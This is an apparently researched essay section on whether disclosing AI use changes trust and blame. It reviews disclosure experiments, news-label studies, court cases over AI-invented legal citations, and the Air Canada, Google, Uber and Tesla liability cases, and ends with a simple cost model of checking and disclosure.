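Trust fell even further when AI use was exposed, for example by an AI detector. But many analysts who stay silent will never be found out, so disclosure is not necessarily the safer choice for every analyst.

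### Why honesty does not make up for it

Schilke and Reimann explain this effect through legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. People expect a professional's work to come from a human, and they learn from a disclosure that some of it didn't. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up divides the loss of legitimacy into three judgements: the work seems less typical of how the job is done, the person seems less committed to it, and the result seems less authentically theirs.

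They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Only the 76 who found this socially inappropriate explained why. When asked whether she was doing her job properly, they mostly wrote about effort and care. One said that people like her "aren't doing their due diligence", and another thought the method seemed lazy and prone to errors.

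These answers show what critics of AI use have in mind, but they are weak evidence for the three-part theory. The researchers defined each kind of legitimacy before asking about it, and their definition of the moral kind included the word "sincere", so it is not surprising that the answers scored highest on authenticity. The other 54 people, over 40 per cent of the sample, had no objection.

The experiment with the dismissal letter tested the theory more directly. Participants who saw that the managing director had used ChatGPT rated him as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Lower ratings on each of these went with lower trust, and the link was strongest for commitment. But the researchers acknowledge that they varied only the disclosure, so they can't tell which judgement came first. Participants might have lost trust in the director first and then rated him lower on the other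 qualities.

### Saying it or having it known

In Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, 547 people read a work email or social media post from someone called JT. They were then told that JT had written it alone, that JT had written it with an AI tool's help, or that the tool had written all of it. They found the text less trustworthy and less authentic when AI was involved, and were less willing to rely on it. They also thought it important for people to disclose AI use, which is the paradox in the title. But the researchers, not JT, told them about the AI, so the penalty here is for known AI use rather than for disclosing it.

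Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, come closest to separating the effect of disclosing AI use from the effect of using it. In the first phase of their experiment, people counted emojis in five pictures and earned a £1 bonus if they got all five right. Some could look up an AI's answer, which was always correct. In the second phase, 491 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, could spend their own money to destroy the bonuses of people with perfect scores. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence and gained them nothing.

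For some targets, these judges saw how many times the person had really used the AI. For others, they saw only what the person had reported. The table gives the average percentage of the bonus that they destroyed:

| Pictures solved with AI | Judges saw the actual use | Judges saw the person's own report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 23.8 |
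| 4 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 35.8 | 32.3 |

How much someone used the AI affected the punishment far more than how the judges found out. Going from no use to full use raised it by about 26 points, while the source of the information changed it by 3.5 points at most.

Judges punished people slightly more when those people said they had not used the AI than when the judges could see that they had not, which Niszczota and Grützner attribute to suspicion. In the last row, people who admitted their use lost slightly less than people whose use was visible. Suspicion can't explain this, because nobody could have used the AI more than five times, so the judges may have given a little credit for honesty.

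That points in the opposite direction from Schilke and Reimann's finding that disclosure hurts even when the audience already knows. But Niszczota and Grützner replaced one source of information with another, whereas Schilke and Reimann added a disclosure to what people already knew. Everyone in the self-report group also had to make a statement, so the judges could not infer anything from the choice to speak, as a client could.

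### Labels on news stories

News organisations have tested disclosure more than most employers have, and their results are less uniform. In *Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2024), Americans found real AI-generated news less trustworthy when it carried an AI label, but no less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources largely offset the loss of trust. An analyst could do the same by citing a source for each figure, which would also make wrong figures easier to catch.

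Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, found that naming an AI as author or co-author in the byline from the start had no significant effect on credibility. Credibility fell when the 997 participants learned only later that the outlet had concealed its use of AI. These results are preliminary, and the byline could still have a small effect, but the contrast fits Schilke and Reimann's finding about exposure.

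A second experiment, in *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025), gave 1,500 people public health messages on subjects such as antibiotics and melanoma. Early disclosure did have drawbacks here, as people found the messages less credible and retained 17 per cent less of the information. According to the abstract, telling people early preserved the institution's credibility, but the full paper reports that the institution's trustworthiness and perceived expertise fell. Both report that a late revelation did more damage. When nobody mentioned AI, participants did not suspect it, so saying nothing would have avoided these effects unless the use of AI was later discovered.

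The wording of a disclosure also affects credibility. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News* describes an experiment in which readers found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted". Prajod, Cools and colleagues varied the amount of detail instead in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026). Each participant read twelve short articles that AI had edited or largely written. The first four carried no disclosure. The other eight carried either a single line or a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

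| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles whose source they checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed disclosures reduce trust and one-line disclosures do not, but their evidence is thin. Trust in the outlet was the same with a detailed disclosure as with none, and trust in individual articles fell only for lifestyle stories. The drop in subscriptions was clearest when the AI had written most of the text, but that result rests on 4 of 18 people. Participants always read the articles without a disclosure first, so some of the differences may reflect boredom or practice.

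The researchers told all 40 participants to read the disclosures and dropped six who missed or didn't read one, so their results describe attentive readers. Two thirds of the remaining 34 said they preferred the detailed version, even though it seemed to put some of them off subscribing.

For Trusting News' *New research*, ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added disclosures to real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. Of those who responded, 42 per cent said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30 per cent said it made them more likely to. Readers chose whether to take part, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to do so. No comparison group read the same stories without a disclosure.

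Two online experiments, run with Toff, made that comparison and found smaller effects. Trust in the news organisation fell by a small but statistically significant amount when it disclosed using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents. The drops for drafting and summarising stories were not significant, and translation made almost no difference. This is odd if people punish AI use in proportion to how much of the work the AI does, since drafting a story is a much bigger job than transcribing an interview.

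In the first of these experiments, more detailed disclosures made people more confident in the organisation, contrary to what Prajod and colleagues found. This may be because the details differed. Trusting News added how and why the newsroom had used AI and said that a human had checked the result. Prajod and colleagues' longest version also revealed that the AI had done the "initial story development, writing, and factual synthesis", which is much more than most readers would guess from one line. Detail seems to recover only some of the lost confidence, since people in the Trusting News experiment were still most confident when there was no label or when the label said that no AI was used.

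The studies also differ on who reacts most. Toff and Simon found the penalty mainly among people who already trusted the news, while in the newsrooms' survey, people who distrusted it reacted worst. This may be because the studies asked different questions. People with very little trust can't lower their rating much further, but they can still tell a survey that a label has made things worse.

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the main disclosure experiments used American, Dutch and British samples, and that in advertising the effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Disclosure commonly lowers trust, but often only slightly, and the effect depends on the work and on what the disclosure says, so a general law that disclosure destroys trust would be too strong. The further loss of trust when people are found out is more consistent,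 though fewer studies have tested it.

### From lower trust to more blame

Nearly all of these experiments measure how people see someone who uses AI when nothing has gone wrong. Niszczota and Grützner used only people with perfect scores, and the professor in the grading experiment made no mistake.

Lower trust could still affect blame later. A client who suspects the analyst of cutting corners may take a wrong figure as proof. In Malle and colleagues' path model, the client would be more likely to believe that the analyst could have caught the error and didn't try. The complaints about laziness and due diligence in Schilke and Reimann's interviews are close to accusations of negligence, made before any harm has occurred. Niszczota and Grützner found that judges who rated AI users as lazier destroyed more of those users' earnings (a correlation of 0.43), though some judges may have rated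 people as lazy to justify having punished them.

Disclosure could also reduce later blame by lowering expectations. A client who has read that a chatbot helped with the report may be less shocked by an invented figure than one who assumed an expert had worked it out. The client may also check the report more carefully and catch the error before it does any harm. In Prajod and colleagues' study, participants checked the sources of more articles when AI use was disclosed, although most said they did so out of interest in the topic.

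These two effects work against each other, and none of these experiments measures which is stronger. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments in which an "AI-generated" label reduced trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. But the participants were judging whether to believe the stories, not reacting to a mistake that someone had pointed out.

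The code-review experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, comes closer. In it, 447 engineers at Microsoft reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. A short message with each piece said whether the author had used AI. If disclosure makes a person with faulty work look negligent, the engineers should have rated the AI users as more irresponsible or lazy, but they did not do so to any detectable degree. This is only partial evidence against the first effect, because the purpose of a code review is to find bugs and these bugs had not harmed anyone.

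In a proper test, everyone would read the same report with the same wrong figure. Some would see a disclosure at the start, some only after learning of the error, and some never. The researchers would measure trust and expectations before revealing the error, and blame afterwards. If early disclosure lowered both trust and blame, the analyst would lose a little trust with every report in exchange for less blame when one contained an error.

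### Whether the penalty is fading

Schilke and Reimann's theory suggests that the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because people may question a person's commitment and sincerity only after noticing that the AI use is unusual. But their 2025 experiments found little sign of this among people used to AI. According to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, the penalty was smaller for participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but general familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no difference.

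Other results look more promising when the audience uses AI. In Niszczota and Grützner's study, judges who often used such systems themselves raised their punishment less steeply as AI use increased. In the newsrooms' survey, over 40 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly said that a disclosure made them trust the story more.

The strongest evidence comes from software companies. The Microsoft paper describes an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9 per cent less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Only 41 per cent of engineers there had adopted it, compared with nearly 98 per cent of the Microsoft participants, whose ratings showed no detectable penalty. The Microsoft participants did take some account of who wrote the code, since they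 rated the same code higher when its author had a senior title. But the title may have been easier to notice than the line about AI.

These findings can fit with Schilke and Reimann's if what matters is whether the person judging uses AI for the same kind of work. Gai's adopters were engineers judging other engineers who used the same tools. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may still think that a professor should grade exams personally. On this view, other analysts would forgive the analyst for using a chatbot much more readily than clients would.

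But none of these studies follows the same people over time. Early adopters probably thought better of AI to begin with, so their leniency doesn't prove that others will become lenient once they adopt it. The Microsoft data are also from October and November 2025, and AI use has spread a good deal since then. Repeating one of the original thirteen experiments every year, with the same wording and a similar sample, would answer the question better than comparing different groups.

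If the penalty does fade, readers will also interpret a lack of disclosure differently. Some of Fang and colleagues' participants thought disclosure unnecessary because AI is now so common in writing, apparently assuming that readers should expect it. A client who already expects AI use learns nothing when an analyst discloses it. It would be more informative for the analyst to say that they did not use AI, but Niszczota and Grützner's judges already tended to doubt such claims.

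## What has happened in real cases

Outside experiments, people have told judges, tribunals and employers that an AI made the mistake. In court, this has seldom spared anyone a penalty, though it can help persuade a judge that a lawyer was careless rather than dishonest.

Real cases can show whether anyone accepted the excuse and what reasons they gave, but not what effect disclosure had. Nobody assigned disclosure at random, and a lawyer who admits a mistake at once probably differs in other ways from one who lies about it. The sample is also skewed, because nobody sues over a correct report, and there is no public record if the analyst's firm quietly refunds the client. Judges decide on penalties and compensation, which may not match how much they blame anyone.

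### Lawyers and invented citations

In Mata v. Avianca, an airline passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for the full decisions, the lawyers could supply only "excerpts", which ChatGPT had also made up and which cited more cases that didn't exist, according to *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations* (Glynn, 2025).

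One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000. The lawyers had taken about ten weeks to start telling the truth after the airline questioned the citations, and Castel objected strongly to their conduct in that period. If they had come clean when the airline raised the issue, he wrote, "the record now would look quite different".

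Other judges have since made similar points about candour. Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI, describes two appeals court decisions from 2026. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been forthcoming. In Lnu v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, citing "this repeated failure of candor".

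Admitting to unchecked AI use has not reliably protected lawyers either. In the Australian case of Dayal, a lawyer admitted that an AI module in his legal software had produced a list of authorities and that he had not checked the list. Charlotin records that the court accepted his apology and acknowledged his candour but still referred him to the state regulator. The regulator later barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years.

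The lawyer responsible for the false citations in Johnson v. Dunn, a 2025 case in Alabama, also admitted using ChatGPT and apologised. The judge removed him and two colleagues from the case, publicly reprimanded all three and referred them for discipline. In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) question whether such harsh penalties are justified when invented citations usually do little substantive harm. They want judges to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes.

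The law firm Kegler Brown contrasts two more appeals. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit only admonished a lawyer who had genuinely accepted responsibility. The Sixth Circuit called another lawyer's misconduct "inexcusable" whatever the intent, took away their fee, removed them from the case and referred them for possible discipline. Candour can't explain the whole difference, because the invented citations in *Dec* were few and did not affect the merits.

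| Case | What the lawyers did after someone noticed the error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, 2023 | Supplied invented excerpts, admitted AI use weeks later | $5,000 fine, shared |
| Dayal, 2024 | Admitted it and apologised | No penalty from the court, referral to regulator |
| Johnson v. Dunn, 2025 | Admitted it and apologised | Removal from the case, reprimand, referral for discipline |
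| Dec | Accepted responsibility | Admonishment |
| Fletcher v. Experian, 2026 | Were not forthcoming | $2,500 fine |
| Lnu v. Blanche, 2026 | Repeatedly lacked candour | $2,500 fine each, six-month suspension |

The candid lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn were arguably punished more harshly than the evasive ones in Mata, possibly because their case came later. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), courts have imposed heavier penalties over time because lighter ones did not deter people. A lawyer who confesses in 2026 might therefore be punished more harshly than one who lied in 2023, even if every judge gives some credit for honesty.

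### A study of 100 cases

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) makes a larger comparison, covering 100 recent US cases involving lawyers and how each lawyer responded once the error came to light. Serious consequences, such as fines or suspension, were much less common when the lawyer admitted the error promptly. They were more common when the lawyer gave misleading explanations, shifted the blame or made further mistakes after being warned. Candour had limits, though, since nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence.

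This is the best available evidence on candour in real cases, but it doesn't prove that confessing reduces the penalty, because conscientious lawyers may make smaller mistakes and also admit them sooner. It is also hard to judge candour from written decisions, because a judge who has decided to be lenient has a reason to describe the lawyer as sincere. Alicke's theory of blame raises the same problem for experiments.

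Feldman drew the cases from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. A lawyer who spots a fake citation and withdraws it before any judge writes about it would not normally appear. Honesty may have worked best in those cases, so the database could understate how much it helps.

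It is also a record of people who got caught, and it has grown quickly. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) counted 719 incidents in it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

The main limitation of these cases is that the lawyers generally didn't disclose their use of AI when they filed. Those who admitted it did so after a judge or an opponent had found the problem, so we can only compare lawyers who confessed after exposure with lawyers who didn't. A lawyer who disclosed AI use on the first page of the brief might have fared better or worse than any of them.

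### What the excuse does for a lawyer

An invented court decision looks like forgery, much as the analyst's invented survey could look like fraud. Blaming ChatGPT gives the judge a less damning explanation, but it doesn't excuse the lawyer's failure to check the citation. Judges can punish lawyers for that failure without finding that they meant to deceive anyone.

Pleading ignorance of the technology doesn't help much. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The filing contained seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented. In May 2026 the judge ruled that not knowing the dangers of AI was "no longer an excuse", and imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour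 course.

The words "no longer" suggest that the excuse once reduced blame somewhat, as one would expect if blame depends on foresight. But the change may be smaller than the phrase implies, because Castel did not let Schwartz off in 2023, when far fewer people knew that chatbots invent things.

A lawyer who uses specialist software has a slightly better argument for blaming the tool than one who uses a general chatbot, because specialist products look more trustworthy. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false information on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. The Australian lawyer used software of this general kind and still had to answer to the regulator.

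Thomson Reuters describes a New Mexico immigration case in which the lawyer, Felipe Millan, had hired a freelance lawyer to do the research. According to Millan, the freelancer returned a brief containing invented cases, which he did not check. Millan pointed out that he had not invented anything himself and had been candid and remorseful, but the court upheld its decision to refer him to the state bar. One case proves little, but it suggests that judges care more about who signed the brief than about whether the unreliable helper was a human or a machine. This differs from the slider experiments, in which people with a human colleague got a smaller share of the responsibility than people with an AI.

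Some of the consequences fall on clients. In the Flycatcher case, a lawyer kept filing false citations and defended himself by saying that "only" 14 out of 60 were invented. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the judge struck out the offending documents and entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client. The lawyer had to pay the other side's legal fees, but the client lost the case, even though presumably nobody thought the client had invented the citations. Legal consequences can therefore fall on someone other than the person blamed.

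### Companies whose AI was wrong

A company that chose to put an AI system in front of the public can't easily claim that it failed to notice the AI. Air Canada tried a more ambitious argument in Moffatt v. Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

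Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in his words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

The airline also tried to shift some of the blame to the customer, because the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He rejected both attempts to shift the blame and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

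Google made a stronger version of the second argument in court, saying that users generally understand that AI answers may contain mistakes. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, had linked two German publishers to scams, apparently because the system had confused them with other companies. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google did not correct the text after receiving a formal demand to stop.

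The Munich Regional Court rejected this on May 28, 2026, in a ruling that became widely known in June. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the overviews were in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left the victims with no legal remedy. The court issued a preliminary injunction against repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. As of mid-June, Google was preparing to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

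The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google still says people can "dig deeper and verify". That is a good reason for readers to be careful, but it does little to help the publishers, who weren't relying on the overview and could do nothing about strangers who read it without checking.

Of these cases, the Google case also comes closest to testing the effect of disclosure. The false text carried a label, which Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, gives as "Übersicht mit KI", or "AI overview". Google had therefore told readers that an AI produced the text, and the court still held the company directly liable. A disclaimer at the foot of the analyst's report might likewise give the consulting firm little protection if someone named in the report sued over a false claim. The client's position is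 different because the client read the warning and decided to rely on the figure anyway.

Neither decision suggests that the companies got more blame because a machine was involved. The airline would probably also have lost if a call-centre worker had given Moffatt the same wrong answer. Both decisions left the company answerable for what its AI had done. The stricter count in Nguyen and colleagues' study is based on the assumption that this should happen.

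### Two fatal crashes

Legal blame for a road death can depend on whom prosecutors charge. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury compared her share of the fault with Uber's.

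The US National Transportation Safety Board had made something like that comparison in 2019. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. But it also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures, poor supervision of its drivers and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

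Benavides v. Tesla also involved a distracted driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending to look for a phone he had dropped. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

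McGee had settled separately with the victims, so Tesla faced the jury alone. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which left most of the fault with the driver. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million.

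Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. Someone who looked only at the damages would conclude that the jury mainly blamed Tesla. The finding and the award are compatible because punitive damages, unlike percentages of fault, are not shares of a fixed total. A juror can think that McGee caused most of the harm and also that Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve a $200 million penalty.

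After the verdict, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had blamed the car even though the driver, McGee, had "from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. His admission therefore didn't clear the company. Tesla's own honesty may also have been an issue, because it had failed to produce some of the crash evidence. The company said this was an honest mistake and that it hadn't thought the evidence was there. Jurors who doubted this explanation could have wanted to punish Tesla for that too, although the verdict doesn't give their reasons.

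In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with a July 9 Chamber brief supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict. If it doesn't, they want punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

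The two crashes differ in too many ways to show a change in public opinion between 2018 and 2025. A criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty, while a civil jury in Florida can divide the fault. Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road, whereas McGee was a customer using a product. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no Arizona jury decided what the company owed.

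### Blame at work

Most mistakes made with AI never reach a court, and a manager decides what happens. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study from Wharton business school in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when more autonomous AI systems go wrong. The findings appear to come from a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at US companies, described in Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Only 17 per cent said their companies let AI agents act autonomously. So in most of these companies a person still directs or approves the AI's work, and managers may be unsure which person should answer for it.

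A survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, had a similar result. Of the 775 leaders surveyed, 37 per cent described ownership of AI-related leadership decisions as inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). Both surveys collected opinions about responsibility in general, and neither followed a real mistake to see who was blamed.

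Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources. Of the employees, 43 per cent said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, which could mean others blame them or they accept responsibility themselves. Of the human resources heads, 41 per cent believed many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding the AI. Someone who is afraid to overrule a system and is then blamed for its mistake is close to being in a moral crumple zone.

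Glean's *Work AI Index* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of workers blame their own mistakes on AI. It gives the example of a financial analyst who uploads last quarter's numbers, skims the AI's summary and sends it to his boss without opening the source file. Three figures turn out to be wrong, and he blames the tool. Glean sells workplace AI software, and the 28 per cent figure shows only how many workers use the excuse, not how many managers believe it.

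What employers call the AI may also matter. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports research by the Boston Consulting Group in which workers were more likely to blame an AI for mistakes when the company presented it as an "employee". Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* describes what may be the same research, a working paper based on more than 1,200 managers. It found that 23 per cent of firms refer to AI agents as employees, and that managers blame the AI when things go wrong. The managers were also 16 per cent worse at spotting the agents' mistakes and 44 per cent more likely to rely on other people to double-check the work. If these findings hold, calling an AI an employee makes it easier for managers to blame it and more likely that they will miss its mistakes.

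Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, told Canadian HR Reporter that employers should treat AI like any other work tool. Discipline is appropriate if a trained employee ignores a clear policy and pastes something a chatbot made up into work for a client. It is harder to justify if the employee followed the policy, used judgement and checked the output, but the work still contained a mistake.

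Under Lapointe's test, the analyst's fate would depend heavily on what the firm had done beforehand, and employers and staff may disagree about that. In the Wharton survey, 78 per cent of leaders thought employees got adequate AI training, compared with 56 per cent of entry- and mid-level employees. A manager could sincerely believe that the analyst knew how to check a chatbot's figures when the analyst had never learned. The test should also cover whether the employee had enough time to check.

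### Which answer the cases fit

The lawyers' cases mostly fit the view that the human gets the blame, but they don't show that AI increases that blame. Few of them are moral crumple zones, because a lawyer can usually check whether a court decision exists. Vasquez's prosecution is closer to one, though she too could have watched the road. The rulings against Air Canada and Google fit the view that blame moves to companies, and neither let the company shift responsibility for its mistake to the victim. Benavides fits both views, since the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but also imposed a very large penalty on Tesla.

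The main support for the view that the machine takes some of the blame comes from workplaces, where some workers and managers say the AI was at fault, though they often have an interest in saying so. Court rulings are poor evidence of this kind of blame, because a judge who privately thinks ChatGPT was mostly at fault can still fine only the lawyer.

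## Whether disclosure makes people more careful or more secretive

Before a judge or manager assigns blame for a mistake, the analyst has already decided whether to check the chatbot's figure and whether to mention the chatbot. Both decisions depend partly on how the analyst expects other people to react, so disclosure could affect how many reports contain errors as well as who is blamed for them.

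Disclosure could give analysts an excuse to check their work less, since they have already warned the client. It could also make them more careful, because an analyst who admits to using a chatbot expects hard questions about every figure. A more pessimistic view is that disclosure mainly punishes honesty, so analysts learn to hide their use of AI. The same rule could have all of these effects, making some analysts more careful and others more secretive.

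### A simple model with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst rates the effort of checking the figures at 1 and the blame for an error at 10, on the same scale. If checking cuts the chance of an error from 0.10 to 0.02, it reduces the expected blame from 1.0 to 0.2. That reduction of 0.8 is less than the effort of checking, so an analyst who cares only about effort and blame won't check.

If disclosing the AI use raises the blame for an error to 13, checking reduces expected blame by 1.04, which makes it just worth doing. If disclosure lowers the blame to 8, checking reduces expected blame by only 0.64, which is not enough. Checking is worth it only when the blame for an error is above 12.5.

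The experiments on blame don't show which case is more realistic. In any case, the analyst's checking depends on how much blame they expect, which may be quite different from how much the client would actually blame them.

The analyst must also decide whether to disclose. Suppose disclosure costs 0.5 in lost trust, and an analyst who stays silent loses 5 if someone exposes the AI use, which happens with chance q. These are the expected costs if disclosure raises the blame for an error to 13:

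| Choice | Lost trust | Checking | Expected blame | Exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, no check | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5q | 1.00 + 5q |
| Silent, check | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 5q | 1.20 + 5q |
| Disclose, no check | 0.5 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Disclose, check | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.76 |

The analyst benefits from disclosing AI involvement only if q, the chance of exposure, is above about 0.15. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss from staying silent is 1.25, and the analyst does better by neither disclosing the AI's involvement nor checking its work.

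If disclosure instead lowers the blame to 8, the loss from disclosing without checking is 1.30, so doing so is worthwhile once q is above 0.06. More analysts would then disclose, but none of them would check. This makes it hard to design a rule that encourages both, because analysts are more likely to disclose when clients are lenient but more likely to check when clients are harsh.

One solution is to make the blame depend on whether the analyst checked. If an error brings 12 units of blame whether or not the analyst checked, checking reduces the expected blame by 0.96, which isn't enough to make it worthwhile. But if clients halve the blame for an analyst who can show that they checked, checking reduces the expected blame from 1.20 to 0.12, which is enough. A disclosure that lists the figures the analyst checked could therefore encourage care better than one that only mentions AI.

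The loss of trust from disclosure also varies between workplaces. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* found no detectable penalty for disclosure among Microsoft engineers, and Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* found no consistent reaction across the studies it reviewed. If disclosure causes no loss of trust, it is the better choice in the model once q is above about 0.05.

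In the model, exposure is also unrelated to errors, but an invented figure may reveal the chatbot's use, as invented citations did for the lawyers. Suppose every error leads to exposure and nothing else does. A silent analyst then loses 15 for each error, so checking saves 1.20 and is worth it. An analyst who stays silent and checks has a total loss of 1.30, still less than with disclosure. People who hide their AI use can therefore have a good reason to be careful with it.

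### Feeling that a warning is enough

The best-known evidence for the excuse view comes from research on conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Some students acted as advisers and could examine each jar closely. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received an adviser's suggestion.

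The estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. In one group, a note in bold type told the estimator that the adviser wanted a high estimate. The jars held $18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the advisers' average suggestions:

| What the adviser gained from | Average suggestion | Excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
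|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | Less than $1 either way |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the suspicion they expect, or they may feel that misleading someone is fair once that person has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and concluded that either can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

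Moral licensing is the more relevant reason here. The analyst gains nothing from a wrong figure but saves time by not checking it, and a disclosure line at the foot of the report could make skipping the check feel acceptable. The researchers printed the disclosure on the form, so the advisers had no say in it, as with a compulsory AI label.

The warning may not protect the client much either. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the US after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Likewise, a client who reads that a chatbot supplied a figure may still plan a budget around it.

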